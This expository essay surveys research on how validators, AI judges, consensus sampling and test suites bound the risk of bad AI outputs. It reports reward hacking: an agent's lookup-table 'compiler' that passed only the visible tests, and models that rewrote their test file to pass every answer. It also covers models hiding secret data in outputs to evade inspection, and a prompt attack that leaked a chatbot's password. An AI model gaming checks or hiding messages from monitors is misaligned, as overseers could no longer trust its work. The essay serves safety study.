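Suppose k = 3 and s = 2. If the models produce some output with probabilities 0.010, 0.009 and 0.008, the two smallest average 0.0085 and all three average 0.009, so the algorithm accepts it 94% of the time. If one model produces an output with probability 0.3 and the other two with probability 0.0001 each, the algorithm accepts it only 0.1% of the time. The algorithm therefore can't often release an output from an unsafe model unless a safe model also produces that output fairly often.

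The proof is short. Picking a model at random produces y with a probability equal to the average over all k models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels this average, so

P(a given round draws y and accepts it) = average of the s smallest probabilities of y.

For each output, the average of the s smallest values is at most the average over any s models, including the s safest. A model's risk is the probability that it produces an unsafe output. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the probability of releasing one in a given round is at most the average risk of the s safest models. Over R rounds, the probability is at most R times that average. If s = 2, R = 10 and two of three models each produce an unsafe output once in a million requests, the algorithm releases one at most once in 100,000 requests, whatever the third model does.

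This bound has the same form as R × G(B) × δ, with the average risk of the s safest models in place of G(B) × δ. The developer doesn't need to know which outputs are unsafe. But the bound is also per request, so the unsafe share of released outputs can be as high as the average risk divided by the acceptance rate A, which may be much larger.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why R matters by bounding how much information can leak. The algorithm behaves exactly as if it had first drawn R outputs from the s safe models. The other models can influence only which of these outputs it releases, or whether it releases any. That leaves R + 1 possible outcomes, so the other models can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information per response. With R = 7 the limit is 3 bits, so leaking a 20-digit card number, which takes 67 bits, would need at least 23 responses. The guarantee covers each request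 separately, so both the leaked information and the risk build up over many requests.

### The price of consensus sampling

The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − A)^R, and A depends on how much the safe models *overlap*. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output.

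When two of three models are safe, the second-smallest probability the models assign to any output is at least the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities, whatever probability the unsafe model assigns. The average of the two smallest probabilities is at least half the smaller safe one, so A is at least half the overlap. If the overlap is 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. Bringing this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the bound on risk to 44 times the safe models' risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can abstain less often without a higher worst-case risk relative to the safe models.

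One test of the algorithm used images from Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model, and the third hid a made-up card number in its images. For 30 prompts, the algorithm never released an image with a hidden number, while picking a source at random would do so a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. The expected rates under the formula are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the observed rates are compatible with them given the small sample.

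The test was easy. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. For a given prompt and key, the third source always produced the same image, which the ordinary model would almost never produce.

Language models may overlap very little, especially on long texts. Suppose a text contains 1,000 places where a writer can choose between two punctuation marks. One model picks the first mark 60% of the time and the other model picks it 40% of the time, independently in each place. Their overlap is then less than two in a billion, even though every text either model writes is harmless, and consensus sampling would practically always abstain. Real models are more consistent within a text, which increases their overlap, but Kalai and colleagues still regard low overlap as a central limitation.

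They suggest using the method where answers are short and tightly specified, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas, or having large models supply only short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the answer. The developer could also multiply every acceptance probability by some factor, capping each probability at 1, but the bound on risk grows by the same factor. None of this helps if the supposedly safe models share a weakness. For example, some prompts that defeat safety training work on many models.

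*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects to the frequent abstentions and proposes a variant that always returns an output, releasing a rejected one if all R rounds fail. The bound on risk then gains an extra term, (1 − A)^R times the probability that such an output is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. However, its safety bound holds only if R is at most the number of models. With five models and A = 0.1, the variant would release a rejected output for at least 59% of requests, and the safe models' low risk does not limit how often those outputs are unsafe.

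According to the paper, unsafe models can also work together by giving ordinary outputs very low probabilities, so that the algorithm rejects more of them. This can increase the share of released outputs that are unsafe. The original bound per request still holds because the algorithm abstains more often, but the variant returns rejected outputs instead of abstaining.

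## More trials do not correct a test that measures the wrong thing

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between a candidate's empirical pass rate and its true pass rate. A candidate with a high true pass rate can still be unacceptable, and running more trials will not reveal this.

Suppose the company in the invoice example has started buying from American suppliers, who write the month before the day. Its archive contains no American invoices. A quarter of the programs with q = 0.90 always read the first number as the day. On the archive they do as well as the other good programs, but they misread nearly every American date, so the company would not want them.

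### The corrected bound

Write U for the set of unacceptable outputs. The accepted distribution gives each output z the probability G(z) a(z)/A, so

bad share = Σ G(z) a(z) / A, summed over z in U.

For outputs in U that are also in B, the low-pass-rate set, Hoeffding's inequality gives a(z) ≤ δ. For the rest of U it gives nothing, and we know only that a(z) is at most 1. Therefore

bad share ≤ [G(U and B) δ + G(U outside B)] / A.

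More trials reduce δ, but G(U outside B) doesn't depend on K. The earlier theorem is still correct, because it bounds only the share of accepted candidates that are in B. To use it to bound the share of bad outputs, we must also assume that every bad output has a low pass rate.

Some of the outputs in U outside B have pass rates just below τ, and a long enough test rejects those too. The ones with pass rates above τ pass more and more reliably as the test gets longer. If no candidate has a pass rate of exactly τ, then as K grows

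bad share → G(U and q > τ) / G(q > τ),

which is the share of unacceptable outputs among the candidates whose true pass rate is above the threshold.

For the invoice programs, the day-first programs make up 5% of draws, and the middling and poor ones are unacceptable as before. With τ = 0.8, the results are:

| Trials, K | Middling programs that pass | Day-first programs that pass | Bad share of accepted programs |
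|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.9% | 99.9% | 39% |
| 400 | 1.1% | nearly 100% | 26% |
| 2,000 | almost none | nearly 100% | 25% |

With 2,000 trials and a margin of 0.05, the original theorem limits the share of accepted programs in B to 0.02%. That bound holds, but one accepted program in four is still unacceptable. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because the day-first programs make up a quarter of all programs with q = 0.90 and pass as often as the others at any threshold. If they did slightly better on the archive, a stricter threshold would increase their share of accepted programs.

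Lingam and colleagues handle this problem by assuming that the cheap model's attempts that pass the validator have the same distribution as the strong model's outputs. They describe this as a modelling abstraction. The assumption is fairly harmless for GSM8K's numerical answers, but less safe for programs that only have to pass unit tests.

### Asking AI judges again

Iyengar measured how often this happens with AI judges, using answers to MATH-500 by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and verdicts on each answer from eight language models. Each trial called one of the eight judges at random, so an answer's pass rate q was the fraction of judges that accepted it. The validator accepted an answer if it passed most of its trials.

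A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Each of these answers has a pass rate of at least 0.75, so a majority of nine random calls accepts it with at least 95% probability, and a majority of a hundred calls accepts it almost always. More calls give a better estimate of how many of the eight judges accept an answer, and most of the judges accept these wrong answers.

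Across all the answers, going from one judge call to a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 0.507 to 0.534 for wrong answers and from 0.931 to 0.955 for right ones. Given 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, a single call would accept 931 of the right ones and 507 of the wrong ones, and a majority of nine would accept 955 and 534. The share of accepted answers that are right would therefore fall from 64.7% to 64.1%.

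The general condition follows from the odds formula, in which the validator matters only through f/t. Write f₁ and t₁ for the false-accept and true-accept rates with one call, and f₉ and t₉ for those with nine. For a single request, nine calls lower the accuracy of released answers exactly when

f₉/f₁ > t₉/t₁,

that is, when they raise the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. In the MATH-500 data the factors are about 1.05 and 1.03.

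A rise in the false-accept rate doesn't by itself lower accuracy. Iyengar gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers have q = 0.75 and the other 40% have q = 0.05. With unlimited calls, a majority vote accepts all of the first group and none of the second, so the false-accept rate rises from 47% to 60%. Suppose p = 0.4. If 90% of right answers always pass and 10% never do, the true-accept rate stays at 90% and accuracy falls from 56% to 50%. But if every right answer has q = 0.6, the true-accept rate rises from 60% to 100% and accuracy rises from 46% to 53%.

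The pooled MATH-500 rates combine questions of very different difficulty, so Iyengar also checked the condition for each question. Nine calls lowered the accuracy ceiling on 61% of questions, but the average ceiling barely changed (0.717 against 0.718). The measured rate of good releases changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, depending on the number of answers drawn, so the extra calls neither helped nor hurt much on this benchmark.

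Repeated calls did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nine calls lowered the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 25% and raised that of right answers by 7%, which cuts the odds that an accepted answer is wrong by about 30%. The ceiling rose on 86% of questions, from 0.569 to 0.638 on average. The rate of good releases rose by 1.2 points with 4 answers per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. So whether repeated judging is worthwhile depends on how many wrong answers most of the judges accept, which a developer has to measure on their own task.

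Judge calls also use up budget that could go toward generating more answers. When a judge call used as much of the budget as an answer, always using nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best allocation on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always using one call scored 0.1 and 2.6 points below it, respectively.

### Nine judges worth about two

Aksu's result that each additional test multiplies the odds by its own f/t holds only if the tests' errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far AI judges fall short of independence. Nine models from seven developers classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct label for each of 1,000 items.

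If k judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation φ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli found φ = 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. However many judges with this correlation a developer adds, the number can't exceed 1/φ, about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct labels.

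People showed moderate or high disagreement on two-thirds of the items, so some of the "errors" are defensible minority readings. The correlation could be lower on questions with clear answers. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes, 2.0, when the judges picked the better of two responses.

Hoeffding's inequality still applies when errors are correlated in this way. In Iyengar's setup, the calls on a given answer are independent because each one picks a judge at random. The judges' errors are correlated across answers because some wrong answers are accepted by nearly every judge and others by hardly any. The wrong answers that nearly every judge accepts are the outputs in U but not in B.

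### A projected failure rate of one in a trillion

Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, made a much stronger claim for repeated checking. They gave a GPT-3.5 customer-service chatbot a secret password and sent it a message that often tricked it into revealing the password. Several copies of a GPT-3.5 checker then voted on each reply. If too many disapproved, the chatbot wrote a new reply.

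To predict the failure rate, they generated 50 replies, 11 of which leaked information about the password, and had each reply checked 50 times. The checkers approved the leaking replies 18.4% of the time and the others 95.3% of the time. If every leaking reply has an 18.4% chance of passing each check, the failure rate falls tenfold each time the total cost rises by the cost of 3.5 unchecked replies. Extrapolating this trend predicts a failure rate of one in a trillion at 41 times the cost of an unchecked reply.

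Watts and Sokol recognised that some bad replies are more convincing than others. Their more cautious estimate gives each of the 50 replies its own approval rate. Under that estimate, reaching a risk of one in a trillion takes about 160 times the resources.

The cautious estimate still assumes that the 11 bad replies represent every kind of bad reply the chatbot can write. Suppose the chatbot sometimes hides the password in the first letters of its sentences, and the checkers never notice. The table shows how likely a sample of 50 is to contain no such reply. It also shows what share of accepted replies would hide the password this way if the checkers caught every other bad reply and approved all the good ones, which make up 78% of the chatbot's replies.

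| Share of draws that are bad but always pass | Chance that 50 draws contain none | Resulting bad share, however many checkers vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 22% | 3.7% |
| 5.8% | 5% | 6.9% |

If a sample of 50 contains no such reply, the 95% confidence limit therefore still allows them to make up to 5.8% of draws. Checking each reply 50 times doesn't help, because it gives no information about replies outside the sample. To show directly that fewer than one draw in a trillion is such a reply, Watts and Sokol would need about three trillion draws without finding one.

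The full system ran once, with six checkers, and rejected a reply after four disapprovals. It generated 1,137 replies and accepted 1,000, of which 32 were bad. This 3.2% rate lies between the two predictions, 2.2% and 4.2%, so both estimates worked reasonably well for a short vote. However, the result doesn't support the projection to one in a trillion. The 32 bad replies could have passed by luck, in which case more checkers would catch them, or they could be replies that always pass. Checking each one another 50 times would have helped distinguish these two cases.

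For the failure rate to keep falling, the checkers must approve every bad reply less often than the good replies the system is meant to release. Watts and Sokol say that checkers need not be near-perfect as long as they have some randomness and don't always agree. That condition is too weak, because randomness on most of the bad replies isn't enough.

### Wider test suites

The most direct remedy is to test for more things. If new tests catch a fraction c of the bad outputs that reliably pass the old ones, G(U outside B) falls by that fraction. Repeating the old tests leaves it unchanged. For example, no number of runs of HumanEval's integer-only tests would have exposed the program that mishandled decimals.

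*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit of 877 AI-written bug fixes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the developers' tests, not just those the benchmark normally uses, exposed 68 incorrect fixes. The auditors also generated tests that compare each fix with the human-written one on the same inputs. These tests found 260 fixes that behaved differently, 215 of which the developers' tests had missed.

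The auditors examined 77 of these suspicious fixes by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. A difference in behaviour may be an accident of the human fix, or concern an input for which nobody specified the right result. Wider tests can therefore reach a point where the request is too vague to determine which outputs belong in U.

The recorded result of a trial can be wrong even when the test is right, if the software that reads the test logs makes a mistake. The review also describes an audit of that software. Correcting it alone changed the verdicts on 64 fixes in one version of the benchmark and 79 in another, overlapping version.

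*SWE-ABS* (2026) looks for gaps in the tests more systematically. A language model writes extra tests from the bug report, the human fix and the existing tests, then rewrites any that accept only fixes that work the same way as the human one. Separate software finds the parts of the code that the fix affects, and the model adds tests for lines in those parts that no test has run yet. This catches errors in code that the old tests never ran, but it can't reveal a requirement that is missing from the bug report, the human fix and the tests.

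### Formal proofs

Even in mathematics, where software can check a proof completely, the test can measure the wrong thing. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel verifies every step. One check is enough, and the kernel practically never accepts an invalid proof. But the check only establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, and somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement.

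*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version is correct. Another omits the requirement that the set be non-empty, which makes it false. A third is trivially true but unrelated to the theorem, so a generator could prove it in one line and pass the check every time.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and the software could certify 398 of them as defects, for example by finding a counterexample to the statement or a contradiction in its assumptions. Many of the others are only warnings, and the collections overlap, so these counts are not error rates. Some defects come from Lean's conventions,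 under which 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, and 2 / 0 also equals 0.

The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean let some proofs appear successful without the kernel's usual check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

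*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives a lower bound on how often wrong translations get through. Language models translated competition problems, each with a single correct answer, into Lean. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to such a problem, the translated statement must be wrong. Lean accepted a proof of at least one answer for 46% of the statements, and proofs of two different answers for 5.4%. So about 12% of the statements with an accepted proof were certainly wrong. This method misses any wrong statement for which Lean accepts a proof of only one answer.

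*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common cause was a small slip by the student, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the matrix dimensions no longer matched. The faithful translation didn't compile, so the system kept revising it until it produced an unfaithful one that did, silently correcting the student's mistake.

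A statement is more trustworthy if experts settled its wording before anyone tried to prove it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, started by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open research problems. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. When somebody announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps, a formal proof confirmed the counterexample using the statement already in the collection.

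Even so, contributors have corrected 291 wrong statements. AI systems regularly try to prove or disprove everything in the collection, and they mostly find errors in the statements. Real solutions to open problems are rare, so even a small share of wrong statements can account for most of the proofs that pass.

Another approach, used in *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), is to require a program, an English description and a formal specification to agree. A proof tool checks that the program meets the specification. To catch specifications that are too weak, GPT-4 writes a new program from the specification alone, and the system compares the two programs' outputs. Similar reconstructions check the English description against the program and the specification. On a small set of textbook exercises, the system accepted 87% of the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. Since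 one language model does all the reconstructing, it could still misread an ambiguous description the same way each time.

### Many requirements drawn at random

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, replace the single test with a large population of requirements, which they call proxies. Each has its own error measure, source of examples and maximum error rate. In their self-driving car example, one requirement covers ordinary driving and another covers hazards, so good performance on routine roads can't make up for hitting an obstacle.

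The developer fixes a model, draws n requirements at random, tests the model on K fresh examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes all of them. Suppose the model exceeds the permitted error rate by more than a margin γ on more than a fraction r of the whole population of requirements. Then the theorem states that

P(the model passes everything) ≤ exp(−n r (1 − exp(−2Kγ²))).

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to one requirement at a time. If the model violates a requirement by more than γ, it passes that requirement's K examples with probability at most exp(−2Kγ²). The model therefore fails a randomly drawn requirement with probability at least r(1 − exp(−2Kγ²)). The draws are independent, so it passes all n requirements with probability at most (1 − r(1 − exp(−2Kγ²)))ⁿ. The bound then follows from 1 − x ≤ exp(−x).

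For the invoice programs, each requirement could be to misread at most 20% of one supplier's invoices. With γ = 0.1, r = 5%, and the paper's choice of K and n for 95% confidence, the company tests 35 invoices from each of 120 suppliers, 4,200 in total. A program that misreads more than 30% of the invoices from each of more than 5% of suppliers passes with probability at most 5%. If the company used all 4,200 trials on one random supplier, such a program could pass up to 95% of the time. Once each requirement has enough trials to expose a violation about half the time, testing more requirements matters more than adding trials to each one.

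Passing every supplier is hard for good programs too. A program that correctly reads 90% of each supplier's invoices has a 2% chance of failing on any given supplier through bad luck, so it passes all 120 only about 9% of the time. Testing 70 suppliers on 100 invoices each gives the same guarantee and accepts this program about 94% of the time, but takes 7,000 trials.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that the theorem doesn't give the probability that a model is bad once it has passed. Inside a sampling loop, the bound on the share of violators among accepted programs is 5%/A, which is 25% if A = 0.2. The developer must also draw the requirements independently of the model under test.

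The guarantee covers only the population of requirements that the developer chose. If the company draws suppliers from its old archive, it will never draw an American one, and the day-first programs will still pass. If it draws from a current list that is 10% American, 120 draws will almost certainly include an American supplier. The theorem also treats a violation on fewer than 5% of requirements as tolerable, however serious it is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write the requirements, but note that it might overlook the same things as the model being tested. They leave open how to choose a population that represents what people want.

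### Defects that no inspection can find

Even an ideal set of tests would miss some defects. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that a generator can hide a secret message in an image, or a vulnerability in a long program, so that not even a superintelligent overseer could find it by examining the output.

Suppose that images with a hidden message have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones for anyone without the key to read the message. Any validator that sees only the image then accepts both kinds equally often, so f = t. By the formula for the bad share, the test leaves the odds of a bad output unchanged. If 1% of the generator's images carry a message, so do 1% of the accepted ones, whatever threshold the developer sets and however many tests the developer combines.

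These results concern defects that a generator plants deliberately, and they don't show that ordinary mistakes are impossible to find. Protecting against planted defects requires information beyond the output itself, such as the probabilities that consensus sampling compares.

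## Reused tests and generators that learn from them

The limit δ on a weak candidate's chance of passing assumes that the validator runs the candidate on K independent trials, drawn without regard to that candidate. Drawing new invoices from the archive for each program meets this condition. Unit tests usually don't, because a developer writes them once, runs them on every candidate, and often shows the generator the results. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on what the generator can learn about the trials before it writes a candidate.

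### Revising a rejected program

The company could tell the language model which invoices its program misread, ask for a revision, and test the revision on 100 newly drawn invoices. Lingam and colleagues revise failed strategies in a similar way, and each new attempt by the cheap model is a new trial.

How often the original generator produces good, middling and poor programs no longer determines what the loop releases. If every revision is good with probability 60% and middling with probability 40%, the bad share of released programs falls from 18% to 11%. But if feedback only helps the model turn poor programs into middling ones, and revisions are 20% good and 80% middling, the bad share rises to 33%, because more programs are close enough to the threshold to pass by luck.

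The bound Rδ for low-pass-rate candidates still holds, because the new trials don't depend on what the generator learned from its failures. A slightly sharper version takes into account that the loop may stop early:

P(attempt i releases an output in B) ≤ δ × P(the loop reaches attempt i).

Adding this up over R attempts gives

P(the request ends in the release of an output in B) ≤ δ × (average number of attempts) ≤ Rδ.

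Dividing the middle expression by the probability that the request ends in a release gives a bound on the share of released outputs in B:

share in B ≤ δ × (average number of candidates tested per output released).

For independent draws without a limit on attempts, the loop tests an average of 1/A candidates per release, so the new bound equals the earlier one, δ/A. The new bound also covers revised candidates and mixtures of easy and hard requests. In the earlier example, with A = 0.5 on half of the problems and A = 0.001 on the other half, the loop tests an average of 501 candidates per release, which gives the correct bound of 17%. A developer can estimate the number of candidates tested per release from the system's logs. If the company tests 5,000 programs and releases 1,000, with K = 100 and η = 0.2, the bound is about 0.17%.

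None of this helps with one trial per candidate, because δ is then too large. Luck can also make revision look more useful than it is. Lingam and colleagues report that more rounds of revision raise the chance that the cheap model solves the problem. If success in any round counts, part of the increase may come from repetition alone. An unrevised strategy that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

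### One test suite for all candidates

Drawing new trials for every candidate takes a lot of work if someone has to find the correct answer to each trial. The company might instead draw 100 invoices once and test every program on them. We call this fixed set the *suite*, S, and assume that the generator learns nothing about it.

Reusing a suite makes errors cluster. Suppose half of the model's programs are copies of the same poor program. With new invoices for each program, a copy passes with probability at most δ, or about one in 3,000. At most one suite in 3,000 is easy enough for the poor program to pass, but if a company reuses such a suite, every copy passes. At least half of the programs it releases will then be copies of the poor one for as long as it keeps the suite.

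To bound this risk, let a_S(z) be the probability that program z passes suite S, and let

W(S) = Σ G(z) a_S(z), summed over z in B.

This is the probability that a fresh candidate is in B and passes this particular suite. Averaged over random suites, a_S(z) is at most δ for every z in B, so the average of W(S) is at most G(B)δ. By Markov's inequality, W(S) reaches G(B)δ/γ with probability at most γ. So with probability at least 1 − γ over the choice of suite,

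share of accepted candidates in B = W(S)/A_S ≤ G(B)δ / (γA_S).

Here A_S is the acceptance rate on the specific suite the company drew. Once the suite is fixed, candidates are still independent of each other, so the company can estimate A_S by running a sample of candidates on that suite.

The table compares the bounds for the original invoice generator, with a margin of 0.2, G(B) = 0.5 and an acceptance rate of 0.244 throughout.

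| Trials, K | New trials for each candidate | Reused suite, 95% confidence | Reused suite, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.7% | 75% | no information |
| 100 | 0.07% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| 150 | 0.001% | 0.025% | 0.13% |

Reuse multiplies the bound by 1/γ, but the bound falls exponentially with the number of trials K, so ln(1/γ)/(2η²) extra trials offset the increase. This takes 38 extra trials for 95% confidence and 58 for 99%. At 95% confidence, a suite of 138 invoices that is reused for any number of programs gives the same bound as 100 new invoices for each program.

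For a single request with at most R attempts, reusing the suite doesn't weaken the bound Rδ if the generator draws its candidates independently of it. The generator could have written all R candidates before anyone drew the suite, so each one in B would pass with probability at most δ.

Both results require the suite to be a random sample of the inputs that matter. They don't cover tests that a programmer chose by hand, such as HumanEval's, because Hoeffding's inequality gives no bound on how well a hand-picked set represents other inputs.

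### Programs that memorise the answers

Suppose that after a program fails, the company sends the model the clerk's answers for the suite and tests the revised program on the same 100 invoices. The model can write a program that passes every trial by looking up each invoice in a table and returning the stored date. If the archive holds 50,000 invoices and the program reads none of the others correctly, its true pass rate is 0.2%. A longer suite doesn't help, because the model can add the extra answers to the table.

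Hoeffding's inequality limits how many suites a fixed program can pass by luck. Here the program depends on the suite, and every suite has some program in B that is certain to pass it. The limit δ therefore doesn't apply, however large K is.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, while hidden tests check combinations that the specification also requires. One task, writing a C compiler, had 46 visible and 299 hidden tests. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output, scoring 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones.

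The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The software that chose between versions used only the visible score, so it picked the table.

Such deliberate exploits were rare in the experiment. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. An agent can therefore fit its program too closely to a test suite without storing any answers.

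More rounds of selection can make this worse. An earlier version of the work, included in the same paper, had agents speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each piece ran on its own, but the real aim was to speed up the training of whole models. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26 percentage points after 10 rounds to 58 after 100.

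### How much feedback is safe

The guarantee no longer holds if the generator sees all the answers, but it can still hold if the feedback reveals less. The bound depends on how many different candidates the feedback could lead the generator to produce.

If the generator learns only that a candidate failed, every rejection gives it the same message. Once its random choices are fixed, the candidate it would produce after each number of rejections is therefore fixed too, whatever tests the suite contains. The probability that at least one of the first R candidates is in B and passes the suite is at most Rδ. This feedback therefore leaves the bound for a single request unchanged, even when the suite is reused.

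If the message after a failure can take m different values, the first candidate can lead to m second candidates, m² third ones and so on. The union bound over all of them gives

P(the request ends in the release of an output in B) ≤ (1 + m + … + m^(R−1)) × δ.

For three attempts, a threshold of 0.8 and a margin of 0.2, the suite sizes needed to keep this below 1% are:

| Message after a failure | Possible candidates in three attempts | Invoices in the suite |
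|---|---|---|
| "Failed" | 3 | 72 |
| Score, in bands of ten percentage points | 73 | 112 |
| Exact score | about 22,000 | 183 |
| Result for each invoice | more than 2^K | no number is enough |

In the last row, each added invoice roughly doubles the number of possible messages but shrinks δ by only 8%. Reporting a score weakens the guarantee much less. But restricting feedback also gives the model less help, since "62% correct" doesn't identify which layouts its program can't read.

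The company could instead limit the length of the programs, which also limits how many answers they can store. A union bound over all possible programs holds no matter what feedback the generator receives. But with 7 bits per character, there are about 2^7000 programs of 1,000 characters, so the company would need a suite of about 61,000 invoices, more than its whole archive.

### Training a model to pass the tests

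Training lets a generator adapt to its validator over thousands of problems. In reinforcement learning for code, the model writes several programs for each problem, the tests determine which ones get a reward, and the training step makes the rewarded programs more likely. The training step also makes false accepts more likely, because they get the same reward as correct programs.

Suppose that out of 1,000 programs for one problem, 200 are right and pass, 10 are wrong and pass, and 790 are wrong and fail. If training removed the failures and kept the proportions among the rest, a new batch of 1,000 would contain about 952 right and 48 wrong programs, all of which would pass. The false-accept rate would rise from 1.25% to 100%, because every remaining wrong program would pass. The share of accepted programs that are wrong would stay at 4.8%. A false-accept rate measured before training is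 therefore a poor estimate of the rate after training, even in this idealised case.

The share of bad outputs can also grow if a shortcut is easier to learn than the task. *Checking the Checkers* distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. This limits what we can conclude from studies such as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), in which coding models train with errors that are redrawn each time a problem comes up. The paper notes that its controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

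Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of decimal numbers, which software can check exactly, and added errors to the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, the false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% by about training step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the models had little to learn from and their accuracy stopped improving.

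When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models added the word to mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off. When it accepted any answer containing "python", they wrote code-like text followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The initial error rate didn't predict the damage. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

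#### Ordinary incomplete tests

Zhang (2026) ran a similar comparison on real programming tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps per run. Five runs used the original tests, which average about three per exercise, and five used the extra tests from MBPP+, which average about 105. In the runs with the original tests, a false accept was a program that passed them but failed the extra ones.

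Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the model and marked the 77 exercises on which some program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on these exercises were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the others. A check that takes little compute can thus find most of the weak test suites before training.

But the share of false accepts among rewarded programs barely grew, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no clear growth either. The untrained models already wrote most of the common wrong programs, and Zhang found no signs of deliberate test-cheating. Models trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new exercises than those trained on the extra tests. The data rule out a gap of more than about 0.75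 points with 95% confidence.

This is close to the idealised calculation, in which training removes failures and leaves the proportions among passing programs unchanged. It counts against the idea that training on incomplete tests always increases the bad share. But the result covers only small models and short training runs, and the extra tests have faults. When Zhang audited all 2,821 false accepts in the main experiment, only 48% were clearly wrong programs. Many of the others failed because of an invalid test input, a mistake in the extra tests or a time limit.

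#### A shortcut that works on every problem

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that cheating grew rapidly in a setting where the same trick works on every problem. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit the file that contains the test, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that every answer passes.

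The experiment began by filtering solutions as rejection sampling does. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these passed by cheating. The researchers then trained smaller models, first to imitate the accepted solutions and then through reinforcement learning with the same editable test as the reward.

After the imitation stage, the models hardly ever cheated. During reinforcement learning, several began to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose its most likely output. Without the imitation stage, it did not learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated even with that stage, so the outcome also depends on the model. In some models, filtered training data with 1.2% bad examples, a share that would be low for most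 uses, was enough to lead to cheating during reinforcement learning.

This result may differ from Zhang's because the type of error is different. Rewriting the test earns a reward on every puzzle, so each success reinforces the same behavior. A gap in one exercise's tests rewards a particular mistake on that exercise, and that mistake rarely earns a reward on other exercises.

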